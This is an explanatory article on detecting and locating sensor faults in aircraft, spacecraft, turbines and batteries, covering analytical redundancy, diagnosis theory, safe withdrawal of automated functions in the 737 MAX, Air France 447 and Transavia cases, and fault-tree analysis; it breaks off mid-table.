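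| Longitudinal accelerometer | Change in velocity through the air | 7.26 s | 3.6 s | 0.78 s |

The accelerometers took longest because a gust also changes the aircraft's speed through the air, so the program had to wait until the discrepancy was larger than a gust could cause. Until the program located a fault, a control system using its results would have flown on the average of the two sensors, which only halves the error. Half a second of a 1.5-degree error may be acceptable in a stable aircraft, but it would be far too long for the unstable fighter that Lala and Harper describe, which can go out of control within a tenth of a second.

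The program also detected two real failures. When a vane's position sensor developed a break, the program identified the vane 24 seconds before the existing software detected a fault, and the existing software could not have determined which of the two vanes had failed. On another flight, the computer that read the first sensor of every pair failed, and all its signals jumped to their negative limits. The program rejected all of them within 1.3 seconds.

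The diagnostic program had trouble locating a positive offset in a normal accelerometer during tight turns. After long analysis, the engineers traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which measure speed relative to the speed of sound. Both were reading 0.05 low. They shared the same pressure openings, so their readings matched and comparing them revealed no fault. When the engineers removed the error from the recorded data and ran the program again, it located the accelerometer fault easily. Because the program relied on analytical redundancy, an undetected error common to both Mach meters had prevented it from diagnosing a fault in a different type of sensor.

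### Why locating a fault costs more than detecting it

The parity method also explains why locating faults takes more redundancy than detecting them. Suppose up to t sensors may be wrong at once. A set of errors escapes detection if Vf = 0, so to detect every case, the designer must ensure that no set of t or fewer errors cancels out.

To locate up to t faulty sensors, the designer must also make sure that no two different explanations f and g give the same residual, which happens when V(f − g) = 0. Each explanation involves up to t sensors, so their difference can involve up to 2t. The designer must therefore ensure that errors in 2t or fewer sensors never cancel out in the residual. The same doubling appears in the repetition code.

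If V contains every available consistency check, errors cancel out only when they look exactly like a real change in x. Both conditions then become simpler. To detect t faults, the system must still be able to work out x after losing any t sensors, and to locate them, after losing any 2t.

Satellite navigation follows this rule. A receiver has four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs four satellites to find its position. With five, it can detect one faulty signal, because any four still give a position to compare with the fifth. But five satellites give only one surplus equation, so the receiver cannot tell which signal is faulty, just as a pilot with two vanes cannot tell which vane is wrong. It needs six to exclude the faulty signal. Even six may not be enough if the satellites are badly placed in the sky, because their columns of V can then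 be nearly parallel and noise can make a fault in one signal look like a fault in another.

The same conditions apply to a control system in which an attacker has taken over some sensors. Here x changes with time, and the system is *observable* if its state can be worked out from a series of readings. The system can detect attacks on up to s sensors if it stays observable after any s of them are removed, and it can recover the true state if it stays observable after any 2s are removed. It can't rely on the errors differing by chance, because an attacker can choose errors that match.

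A similar rule applies to computers that test one another. In a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien proposed in 1967, a healthy unit reports correctly on any unit it tests, while a faulty one may report anything. To locate up to t faulty units, the system needs at least 2t + 1 units, and at least t others must test each one. Suppose there were only 2t units, split into two equal groups, and every unit passed its own group and failed the other. The reports would be the same whichever group was faulty.

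With three units in a ring, A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If A alone is faulty, C fails A and B passes C, whatever A reports about B. No fault in B or C alone could produce those results, so a single fault can be located. The model needs only 2t + 1 units to locate t faults, compared with 3f + 1 for Byzantine agreement with f faults, because a trusted observer collects all the reports. Without one, the units would also have to agree on what each had reported.

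Counting sensors can be misleading if two faults affect a system in the same way, or if a fault looks like an ordinary disturbance. To detect a fault, a residual must respond to it but not to disturbances such as wind. To isolate it, as the FDITOOLS guide explains, some residuals must also be insensitive to certain other faults, which the designer treats as extra disturbances. Each fault or disturbance that a residual must be insensitive to uses up some of the available redundancy.

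Dallabona and colleagues found several faults in their model of a wind turbine that cannot be told apart from other causes. Extra friction in the cylinder that turns a blade looks exactly like a change in the force of the wind, so the model's standard sensors cannot detect it. A sensor for that force would make the friction detectable, but a fault in the new sensor would then look the same as friction. Duplicating the existing sensors would not help either. Two faults in the valve, excess friction and a defective coil, enter the same equation and also cannot be told apart, but a diagnosis can still identify the valve as faulty.

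In other cases, diagnosis needs a duplicate sensor. Cheng and colleagues consider a battery cell with sensors for its voltage, its current and the current that reaches the load. These three sensors can locate an internal short circuit, but they cannot distinguish an external short circuit from a fault in the load-current sensor. A second load-current sensor makes this possible. If the two load readings differ, one of those sensors is wrong, and comparing them with the cell current shows which. If the two load readings agree but differ from the cell current, current is leaking through an external short.

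Larger battery packs may need fewer of these extra sensors. Suppose a pack's cells are in parallel groups, the groups are in series, and every cell has its own current or temperature sensor. A pack with one group needs two load-current sensors to locate every fault that Cheng and colleagues consider. A pack with two groups needs one, and a pack with three or more needs none, because the same load current passes through every group and each group provides another estimate of it.

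The turbine model also contained some redundancy that did not help diagnosis. Dallabona and colleagues started with 13 sensors, one for the supply pressure and four for each of the three blades. Six were enough to distinguish the same machinery faults, provided they measured each cylinder's position and the pressure in one of its two chambers.

### Several explanations and how to choose between them

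A diagnosis often ends with several explanations that fit the evidence. In 1987 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a general theory of how to find them, now known as *consistency-based diagnosis*. The method requires a description of how each component behaves when working correctly, but not of how it fails.

Suppose vane 1 reads 4 degrees and vane 2 reads 19, while a calculation from the accelerometer and the speed sensor gives 4. Vanes 1 and 2 cannot both be healthy. Nor can vane 2, the accelerometer and the speed sensor all be healthy. Each of these sets is a *conflict*. A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict, and it is *minimal* if no component can be dropped from it. There are three minimal diagnoses:

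- vane 2 has failed
- vane 1 and the accelerometer have failed
- vane 1 and the speed sensor have failed

If each component fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the first explanation is about 5,000 times as probable as the other two combined. The ratio would be even higher if we accounted for the need for the errors in either pair to match. But if ice disables vane 1 and the speed sensor together once in 100,000 flights and makes them agree on a wrong answer, the first explanation is only ten times as probable as the failure of that pair.

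After the system removes vane 2, the next disagreement is harder to resolve. If vane 1 differs from the calculated angle by 1 degree, the fault may be in the vane, the accelerometer or the speed sensor. Any one of these faults would explain the disagreement, so each is a minimal diagnosis. Sometimes one action is safe whichever component has failed, so the system doesn't need to identify it. Otherwise, it has to gather more evidence.

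An *active test* changes what the system is doing so that the remaining explanations predict different results. Assume that lift is proportional to the angle of attack, measured from the angle that gives no lift, and to the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft is flying level at 4 degrees when the 1-degree discrepancy appears. The pilot can pull up until the lift doubles at the same speed, or fly level at a speed that doubles the air pressure. Working through the three possible faults gives these discrepancies:

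| Possible fault | Before the test | Twice the lift, same speed | Level flight, twice the air pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset in the vane | 1° | 1° | 1° |
| Constant offset in the accelerometer | 1° | 1° | 0.5° |
| Air pressure measured 20 percent too low | 1° | 2° | 0.5° |

Changing speed shows whether the vane is at fault. If it is not, pulling up shows whether the fault is in the accelerometer or the speed sensor. These tests take time, and pulling up is a bad idea if the aircraft may already be close to a stall. They also depend on assumptions about the kind of fault, which Reiter's theory did not need. In 1987, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams proposed a method for choosing among several available tests by picking the measurement that should remove the most uncertainty on average.

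The F-8 flights included an accidental example. The engineers made one pitch-rate gyroscope report half the true rate of rotation. The program detected the fault during a pitching manoeuvre, which ended before the program could identify the faulty gyroscope. With hardly any rotation to measure, both gyroscopes read close to zero and the disagreement disappeared. When the aircraft pitched again, the program located the fault in about a second. Deckert suggests notifying the pilot when a diagnosis runs out of time, since the pilot's response could create better conditions for the next attempt.

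A theorem in *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conditions for locating a fault can change during operation. The paper extends the idea of fault directions to nonlinear systems, representing each fault by its effect on the sensor outputs and their rates of change. It defines a fault as isolable if its direction lies outside the space that all the other faults can produce together, so that the smallest angle between the direction and that space is greater than zero. When the angle is zero, no fixed linear combination of the outputs and their rates of change can isolate the fault. Because the directions depend on the state of the system, the same fault may be isolable a few seconds later.

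For a designer, this result is more useful for ruling out isolation than for confirming it. A fault that fails the condition is impossible to isolate in this way, but one that passes may be too, because the condition compares each fault only with other faults and not with an unknown change in the state. For example, faults in two identical vanes would pass because an error in each changes a different output, but they are inseparable in practice because nobody knows the true angle.

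Taheri and colleagues also built a neural-network fault estimator and tested it on a simulated spacecraft with four reaction wheels, which turn the craft by changing their spin. Two wheels lost 75 and 50 percent of their effectiveness for overlapping periods. The estimator tracked both faults more accurately than a version that used ordinary gradient descent, but the two versions estimated the spacecraft's attitude about equally well. In a second test with added sensor faults, the estimator kept its error estimate for the healthy yaw sensor near zero, while the gradient-descent version's estimate drifted.

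Four wheels control only three axes, so the torque from one wheel can equal a combination of torques from the other three. The spacecraft's motion at a single moment would not be enough on its own to tell faults in all four wheels apart. The estimator is biased towards explanations that involve few components, which helps only if few have failed. Using three vanes relies on much the same assumption that few have failed.

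### Thresholds, delays and the wrong component

Wheeler and colleagues calculate how often a threshold misses faults and raises false alarms. In their example, a small aircraft compares its two altitude sensors every 0.05 seconds and raises an alarm if the readings differ by more than 9 metres. The comparison detects a fault with a probability of 0.9995. Nearly all the misses occur when both sensors have failed by the same amount, so their errors cancel. But when no fault is present, each comparison has a 2.71 percent chance of raising a false alarm, or about one false alarm every two seconds. These numbers illustrate the method and do not describe a real product.

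Waiting for confirmation would help. If the noise is independent from one sample to the next, requiring four alarms in a row reduces the rate to about one false alarm in 26 hours, at the price of a delay of up to 0.2 seconds. Detecting smaller faults costs more time. Deckert's formula for the averaging window on the F-8 is equivalent to

N = 2(14.6σ/B)²,

where N is the number of samples, σ is the noise of one sensor, and B is the smallest offset to be located. Halving B makes the window four times as long.

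A longer window does not remove errors in the model. Dallabona and colleagues show that a fault is certain to stand out only if its effect on the residual is larger than the combined effect of disturbances and wrong parameters. In their turbine, the friction coefficients are uncertain by 80 percent and the stiffness of the oil by 40 percent. Errors of that size can mask a small leak. Wheeler and colleagues describe how an altitude estimate drifts when a computer calculates it by adding up the aircraft's rate of climb, because small errors accumulate. A filter can remove the drift, but it also removes any constant offset, which may be the fault itself.

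On the F-8, correcting for such errors took a lot of work. The engineers replaced the attitude gyroscopes, which were not accurate enough. They also found that the altimeters lagged and stuck by an uncertain 10 to 30 metres, when they had expected the main error to be the 3.4-metre steps in the reading. Deckert concludes that a method needing this much attention for each aircraft, or each replacement sensor, would be impractical for a fleet. Deciding whether a slow change in a residual came from a fault or from an error in the model mattered much more than choosing the best statistical test.

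The allowance for model error protected healthy sensors. When the engineers made the assumed lift 10 percent too low, the program sometimes could not decide between the vanes at high angles of attack, but it never chose the wrong one. This is encouraging, but it falls well short of proving that the program met the designers' target of at most one wrong decision in 10,000. Showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake, and Deckert says that nine hours of flight were too few to measure the error rates. Wheeler and colleagues say that a major reason aircraft makers still prefer duplicate hardware is the lack of tools for proving that analytical redundancy is reliable.

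Removing the wrong component can be much worse than removing nothing. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and the crew shut down the right engine. The shaking coincidentally eased at about the same time, which seemed to confirm their choice. The damaged engine lost power as they approached the airport, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

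## The case for withdrawing the function when the fault cannot be located

When two sources disagree and there is no way to tell which is right, the system can stop acting on both and move to a state that is safe whichever has failed. This avoids the risk of removing the wrong component, because the system doesn't have to choose between them.

It matters which component has failed only if different faults call for different actions. A mechanic who is going to replace a wind turbine's valve anyway does not need to know whether it has too much friction or a defective coil. A control system can use the same reasoning. For each candidate fault h in the ambiguity group, let S(h) be the set of actions that are safe if h is the fault. The system then looks for an action that belongs to every one of these sets:

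S(h₁) ∩ S(h₂) ∩ … ∩ S(hₙ).

If one action is safe whichever suspected component has failed, the system can take that action and leave the diagnosis until later. Otherwise, it has to gather more evidence, but only until the same action is safe for all the remaining suspects, even if it still can't tell which of them has failed.

### 180 knots or 250

Suppose a pilot has two airspeed readings, 180 and 250 knots. One is right and the other is wrong by a constant 70 knots. The pilot wants to fly at 210 knots. The aircraft stalls below 150 knots, and speeds above 260 can damage its extended flaps.

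If the automatic throttle follows the first source and that source is reading 70 knots too low, it adds power until the source reads 210 and the aircraft is flying at 280. If the throttle follows the second source and that source is reading too high, the aircraft slows to 140 and stalls.

The pilot can also ignore both readings and set a fixed nose attitude and engine thrust. At a given weight and flap position, each combination of attitude and thrust produces a particular speed, so the pilot picks one that gives about 210 knots.

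| True speed now | Follow the source reading 180 | Follow the source reading 250 | Fixed attitude and thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 knots | 210 | 140, stalled | rises towards 210 |
| 250 knots | 280, above the flap limit | 210 | falls towards 210 |

The fixed setting works even if both readings are wrong, because it uses neither. It does depend on other instruments, which must be unaffected by the fault. BEA's *Incidents to the Boeing 737-800 registered F-GZHO operated by Transavia France* (2020), a report by the French accident investigation authority, explains that each side's air data unit on that aircraft uses its own angle-of-attack sensor to correct the air pressure from which it calculates speed and altitude. A faulty sensor therefore corrupts the angle-of-attack, speed and altitude values on its side. It does not affect measured pitch attitude, which comes from inertial sensors,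 or measured engine speed.

The 737-800's procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on those two unaffected measurements. According to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, which reproduces much of the French report, a crew with flaps extended must disconnect the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight directors (display bars that show pilots where to point the nose). The crew then sets the nose 10 degrees up and the engines to 80 percent. Pilots memorize these steps and perform them before working out which instrument is wrong.

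Whether this is the best choice depends on how good the diagnosis is and how well people cope without the automation. Suppose that following a wrong reading would lose the aircraft. Let ε be the probability that the reading the crew prefers is wrong, and let w be the probability that the crew loses the aircraft by flying it without automation. Withdrawing is safer when

w < ε.

A crew that is 99 percent sure of a reading should still withdraw the function if flying by hand ends in disaster less than once in 100 such cases. If the diagnosis were wrong only once in 10,000 decisions, as the F-8 designers wanted, withdrawal would make sense only if flying by hand ended in disaster less often than that.

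### Functions that switch themselves off

A self-checking pair stops sending output when its two halves disagree, without a pilot's help. Airbus builds its flight control computers this way, with one channel that calculates commands and another that monitors them. If the comparator can no longer trip, the pair is effectively a single computer, but the failure doesn't show in normal operation. Designers therefore add tests that force a disagreement and check that the outputs disconnect.

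Under European certification rules for automatic landing, a fail-passive system no longer completes the landing after it disconnects, but it must not leave the aircraft significantly out of trim or off its path. An autopilot does not meet this requirement if it trims against a growing error for a minute and then disconnects, so that the nose pitches sharply.

Flight control computers can also withdraw functions in stages. BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) describes an aircraft with five sources of airspeed: three air data units, the standby instrument system, and a backup value. The computers calculate the backup value from angle of attack and weight or from pressure sensors in the engines, without the usual speed probes. They compare each source with a reference value based on the sources they still treat as valid.

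| Valid speed sources | Flight control law | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Normal | Full protection against stalling and other extremes, autopilot, automatic thrust |
| Two | Alternate | Protection that may be weaker, autopilot, automatic thrust |
| Only the calculated backup | Direct | None of these |

Stall protection is among the first functions to weaken because it can override the pilot. If it acted on a false angle of attack, it could push the nose down while the pilot was correctly pulling up. MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320's Stall Protection* (2026) says older Airbus aircraft switch the protection off when they lose trustworthy air data, because acting on false data would be more dangerous than relying on the pilots.

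Spacecraft have a broader version called *safe mode*. The spacecraft stops its planned work, turns off equipment it can do without, points its solar panels at the Sun if it has them, and waits for instructions from Earth. This keeps it powered and in contact through many possible faults, so the onboard computer doesn't need to work out which one has occurred. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Engineers found the cause and returned the probe to normal operation by 7 July, even though a signal took about four and a half hours to travel each way.

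During the flyby, New Horizons would have been safe waiting for help from Earth, but the spacecraft would have missed its chance to study Pluto, which was the purpose of the mission. For those few days, engineers had programmed it to correct a fault and rejoin its schedule on its own.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function that could have been withdrawn with little loss, but in two accidents the function kept acting on data from a failed sensor. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, their housings produce lift that tends to raise the nose, which makes the control column feel lighter than certification rules allow. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack became too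 high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight, so it could not detect a disagreement between them. An early version activated only if the accelerometers also registered a high load, which would have given some protection against a bad vane. Boeing dropped this condition in 2016 when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where that load would not occur. It also raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An activation took just under ten seconds. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their electric trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

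The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Regulators allow failures in that class to happen more often. The classification depended on pilots recognising the movement and countering it within seconds. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the failed vane that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not also have to deal with a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

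Boeing was in effect relying on the crew to withdraw the function, using two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. One crew did so on 28 October 2018, on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Denpasar to Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators describe the flight in their final report of October 2019. Mechanics had fitted the aircraft with a used left vane that read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain recorded the disagreements in speed and altitude in the aircraft's log, but not the stall warning that had shaken his control column for most of the flight, or that he had needed the switches.

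The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming it back up, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to counter MCAS. All 189 people on board died. The pilots should have seen an alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing had mistakenly made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

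On 10 March 2019, the left vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX ten seconds after the pilots raised its nose for take-off. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the captain's control column then shook to warn of a stall. His displayed speed dropped from 170 to 156 knots, and the band marking the minimum speed rose to 170 knots, 9 knots above the real airspeed. The flight director's bar moved rapidly to 10 degrees below the horizon.

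These pilots knew about MCAS. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* recounts that they had received the bulletins issued after the Lion Air crash and had attended training on the function. After MCAS had activated twice, they turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. By then the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near take-off thrust, and the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They restored the electric trim, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

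According to text that a pilots' forum reproduces under the title *Official Report*, the crew also missed a step. Calculations and simulator tests indicate that a warning of disagreeing airspeeds appeared five seconds after the column began to shake. That warning calls for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, in which pilots disconnect the automatic throttle. The crew withdrew one of the two functions that depended on the vane but left the other, the automatic throttle, engaged. If they had disconnected it and reduced thrust, they probably could have turned the trim wheel.

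Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS and its reliance on one sensor. French and American investigators accepted that MCAS was central, but objected that the final report paid too little attention to what the crew did. Both positions fit the arithmetic above. If there is a substantial chance that pilots will mishandle withdrawing the function, it is unwise to rely on them alone to do it.

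The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The software now compares both vanes, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight without determining which vane is wrong. It also allows only one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high, and limits the stabilizer movement so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The alert for disagreeing vanes works on every aircraft, and pilots must train for these failures in a simulator.

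The redesigned system loses MCAS whenever either vane fails badly enough, so it loses it about twice as often as a system with one vane. This is acceptable because the aircraft is safe without MCAS. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) flew the MAX with MCAS inactive and reported that the aircraft remained stable and did not tend to pitch up. If it had been unstable, switching MCAS off could have replaced one danger with another.

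A bad vane still corrupts the speed, altitude and stall warning on its own side. EASA therefore asked for a third source of angle of attack, which a computer would calculate from other sensors, a method called analytical redundancy. In December 2022 the US Congress made this compulsory for the whole MAX fleet, along with a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Existing aircraft must have both within three years of the FAA certifying the largest version, the 737-10. The FAA had not certified it by the end of 2025, so the three years had not begun.

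### Leaving the pilots to sort it out

Critics of withdrawal object that it often passes the ambiguity to someone else without resolving it. When a computer disconnects because it cannot determine which speed reading is correct, the pilots must unexpectedly take over flying, with the same conflicting readings and less help.

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its speed probes. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls changed to alternate law, which removed the stall protection. According to BEA's final report of 2012, the speed on the captain's display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all the speed readings were valid again after about a minute.

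When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight with suitable thrust, and the pilots needed only to maintain its attitude and thrust. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. As the aircraft slowed further, the measured speed fell below 60 knots, where the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stopped the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, which could make lowering the nose seem like a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

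The withdrawal was also incomplete. The flight directors disappeared and came back several times, and their bars sometimes showed nose-up commands. The unreliable-airspeed procedure required the crew to switch them off, but the crew had not done so.

Air France 447 is strong evidence that a trained crew can fail to take a safe action even when it is simple. It is weaker evidence that the computers should have kept flying the aircraft, because ice affected all three main speed probes at nearly the same time and voting among them could have chosen a wrong speed. The autopilot would have needed a data source that did not depend on the probes to stay in control.

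A similar loss of air data occurred much closer to the ground on 6 July 2026, as a British Airways Airbus A320 approached London Heathrow. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has so far given only a brief account, which appears in BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*. An air data unit failed, triggering a stall warning. The crew flew in alternate law and declared an urgency. A second stall warning occurred at 3,000 feet "with possible aggressive recovery". The crew declared an emergency and landed without further incident.

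De Vries (2026) points out in *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* that a stall warning is weak evidence of a stall when the data behind it are suspect. The pilots may have to decide within seconds whether to push the nose down, which is necessary if the warning is real and dangerous near the ground if it is false. The rule at the start of this section does not guarantee that any one action will be safe in both cases. At a reasonable height, the usual response of easing the nose down and adding power is the closest a crew can get to such an action.

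The Heathrow event does not yet prove that the crew or the design performed badly. IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* reports that the crew abandoned the first approach, held while they worked through checklists, and then received the second warning. It also notes that the AAIB has neither said that the aircraft stalled nor confirmed press claims of a pilot's blunder. An A320 has three air data units, so the loss of one should have left two to compare. The aircraft's reversion to alternate law is still unexplained.

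### Two crews that diagnosed first

The Transavia incidents of February 2018 are a better test of whether pilots should withdraw the function before diagnosing the fault, because two crews had the same fault on successive days and neither followed the steps of the procedure in order.

On 7 February, after a maintenance inspection, a Transavia Boeing 737-800 took off from Norwich at night with two pilots and one passenger. As the captain raised the nose, an alert warned that the two airspeeds disagreed. The crew quickly noticed that the standby instrument matched the left display but not the right. They kept the autopilot, flight directors and automatic throttle on and flew to Paris. By 20,000 feet, the right display read about 2,000 feet and 30 to 40 knots lower than the left. The crew read the unreliable-airspeed procedure and checked the left speed against its table of attitudes and thrusts,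 but did not otherwise apply it.

The alerts gave the crew little help in finding the cause. A faulty vane triggered all three alerts, for speed, angle of attack and altitude, but the angle-of-attack alert was the slowest. According to BEA, it required a difference of 10 degrees for 10 seconds, while the speed alert required 5 knots for 5 seconds and the altitude alert 200 feet for 5 seconds. On both flights the speed alert came first, so a crew that went by the first alert would have started with the speed probes, which were working.

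A technician in Paris then had to find the fault with only the three alerts recorded in the log to go on. He checked the vane and found that it moved freely. FlightGlobal reports that he did not test the stall warning computer for a recorded failure, although the troubleshooting manual required it after an angle-of-attack alert. According to BEA, he thought that ice might have caused the problem and since melted. The same test after the next flight showed that the sensor needed replacing. A sticky substance inside it had jammed one of the two devices that convert the vane's movement into an electrical signal. Flight data contained signs of the fault from as early as March 2015.

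The next morning the aircraft left Paris for Marrakesh with 173 passengers. During the take-off run, the instructor, in the right-hand seat, noticed a 10-knot difference between the two speeds, and the alert followed at 90 to 95 knots. The crew could still have stopped, because they did not have to continue the take-off until 134 knots. They continued, identified the right side as faulty, and engaged the autopilot. They disconnected the automation only after levelling off at 9,000 feet, with the nose at 4 degrees and the engines at 75 percent. They later re-engaged the left autopilot and returned to Paris.

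Both crews correctly identified the faulty side, and both flights ended safely. But the investigators concluded, as Aerossurance reports, that pilots must disconnect the automation before any analysis. An autopilot on the side of the bad vane would have received false speed and altitude, and the crews could not have known in advance that the standby instrument would show which side was wrong. Two successes are also too few to show whether the crews' method would choose wrongly once in a hundred times.

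The pilots reasonably objected to the prescribed setting because they were climbing safely with the nose about 15 degrees up and did not want to reduce both attitude and thrust just after take-off. Some of the company's own instructors had advised keeping the higher values. Boeing replied that 10 degrees and 80 percent are safe during take-off, that it had wanted as few memorised steps as possible, and that the captain is still free to judge the situation. Both settings were probably safe whichever side had failed, but the second crew delayed disconnecting the automation as well as changing the setting, and the first crew never did either.

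On the runway, the simplest way to withdraw the function is to stop the aircraft. The investigators advise crews who doubt their speed readings to consider rejecting the take-off while they still can. The AAIB recorded two rejected take-offs in summer 2021, when wasps and bees nested in the speed probes of several aircraft at Heathrow. Once the aircraft is too fast to stop, the safe action is to climb at a known attitude and thrust.

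### Making the handover easier

The best reply to the objection is that designers and airlines can make a bad handover less likely. Airlines can train pilots to fly the safe setting until it becomes routine, and designers can put the information pilots need for it on the displays.

Before Air France 447, training had concentrated on unreliable airspeed at low altitude, and neither co-pilot had practised the procedure or manual flying at cruising altitude. BEA recommended regular training in manual flying, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack indicator in the cockpit. According to de Vries, unreliable airspeed and flying in degraded control laws are now standard in recurrent training. Even so, crews can know a procedure without being able to carry it out automatically. The Transavia crews told investigators that they knew the procedure well, but their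 instructors' advice contradicted it.

Airbus also developed a display for some aircraft that replaces the speed scale with coloured bands based on angle of attack. Pilots switch off all the air data units and keep a marker in the green band. They do not have to find the faulty probe, because the display does not use any of the speed probes. It does need working angle-of-attack sensors, so it would not have helped with a fault like the Transavia one.

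The A350 is designed to avoid the handover altogether. With five speed sources, its computers can usually reject the bad ones and keep the autopilot working, so its unreliable-airspeed procedure allows the crew to leave the automation on. On 28 May 2023, an Air France crew flying from Osaka had reason to use that procedure after their A350's nose cone collapsed and disturbed the air around the probes. The damage affected four of the five sources at various times, and the controls changed to alternate law and back three times.

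The crew left the automation on for most of the return flight. When the flaps extended for landing, the displayed speeds suddenly dropped and diverged. The pilots selected the calculated backup speed on one display, disconnected all the automation and landed by hand. BEA found that the automatic systems were still working and that the crew could have used them for the whole approach. It recommends keeping them on in less favourable conditions. With this many speed sources, the chance w that the computers are following a bad source may be smaller than the chance ε that tired pilots make a mistake, so the comparison can favour the automation.

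The crew had little chance of making that comparison. Neither their training nor the manual prepared them for such rapid changes, and the manual wrongly stated that the control laws would never use a rejected source again. Selecting the backup speed changed what the pilots saw but not the data the autopilot used. Once they were flying by hand, they had trouble finding the table of safe attitudes and thrusts. Airbus had deliberately left the table out of the procedure because it considered it very unlikely to be used, and Air France had removed a shortcut to it from the pilots' tablets. When they found the table for the approach, it stopped at 210 tonnes, so they had to extrapolate for their 248-tonne aircraft.

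## How fault trees account for faults that cannot be located

A designer choosing between a third sensor, a better diagnosis and an automatic switch-off needs to know how often each design would fail. Engineers usually work this out with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. According to Boyer's NASA training slides, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2017), Boeing and Bell Labs developed the method around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons.

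*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide written for NASA, explains how to handle a fault that a system cannot locate, which an ordinary fault tree leaves out. It also describes why NASA gave up numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. A calculation early in the Apollo programme had given a very low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home.

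### From the top event down

The *top event* is whatever the designer wants to prevent, such as a flight computer using a wrong angle of attack. The analyst lists what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those, and stops at *basic events*, which are faults with known or estimated probabilities.

Logic gates connect the levels of a fault tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the faults are independent. The output of an OR gate occurs if any input does, and adding the probabilities is accurate enough when they are small. The output of a k-of-n gate occurs if at least k of its n inputs do. If each input has a small probability q, the output's probability is roughly qᵏ multiplied by the number of ways to choose k inputs from n.

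Suppose three vanes feed a voter. The computer gets a wrong angle if the voter fails or if at least two vanes fail, so the tree has an OR gate at the top, with the voter on one side and a 2-of-3 gate on the other. Four combinations are enough to cause the top event:

- the voter
- vanes 1 and 2
- vanes 1 and 3
- vanes 2 and 3

A fault tree's *minimal cut sets* are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. If each vane fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴, the three pairs of vanes contribute 3 × 10⁻⁸ to the probability of the top event.

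The list of cut sets is useful even without probabilities. A cut set with one member, such as the voter, is a fault that causes the top event on its own. If a cut set consists of identical parts, such as two vanes, one manufacturing defect or one patch of ice could trigger the whole set. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that when analysts add probabilities, less than 20 percent of the basic events usually account for more than 90 percent of the top event's probability.

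If the third vane is removed, an AND gate over the other two is correct only if the computer can always identify which one has failed. It cannot do so when the two vanes disagree and there is no other evidence. An analyst who assumes that one healthy vane is enough and uses the AND gate anyway will find a single cut set, the failure of both vanes, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and will wrongly conclude that two vanes are three times safer than three.

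The correct tree depends on what the design does when the two vanes disagree. If it disables the function, the analyst needs two trees, as for a self-checking pair. The first tree covers loss of the function and uses an OR gate, which gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The second covers the function acting wrongly and uses an AND gate, because both vanes must fail and their readings must match, so the probability is at most 10⁻⁸.

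### The targets for airliners

Whether those probabilities are acceptable depends on how much harm each event does. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on complying with the US safety rule 25.1309, gives these limits:

| Class of event | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
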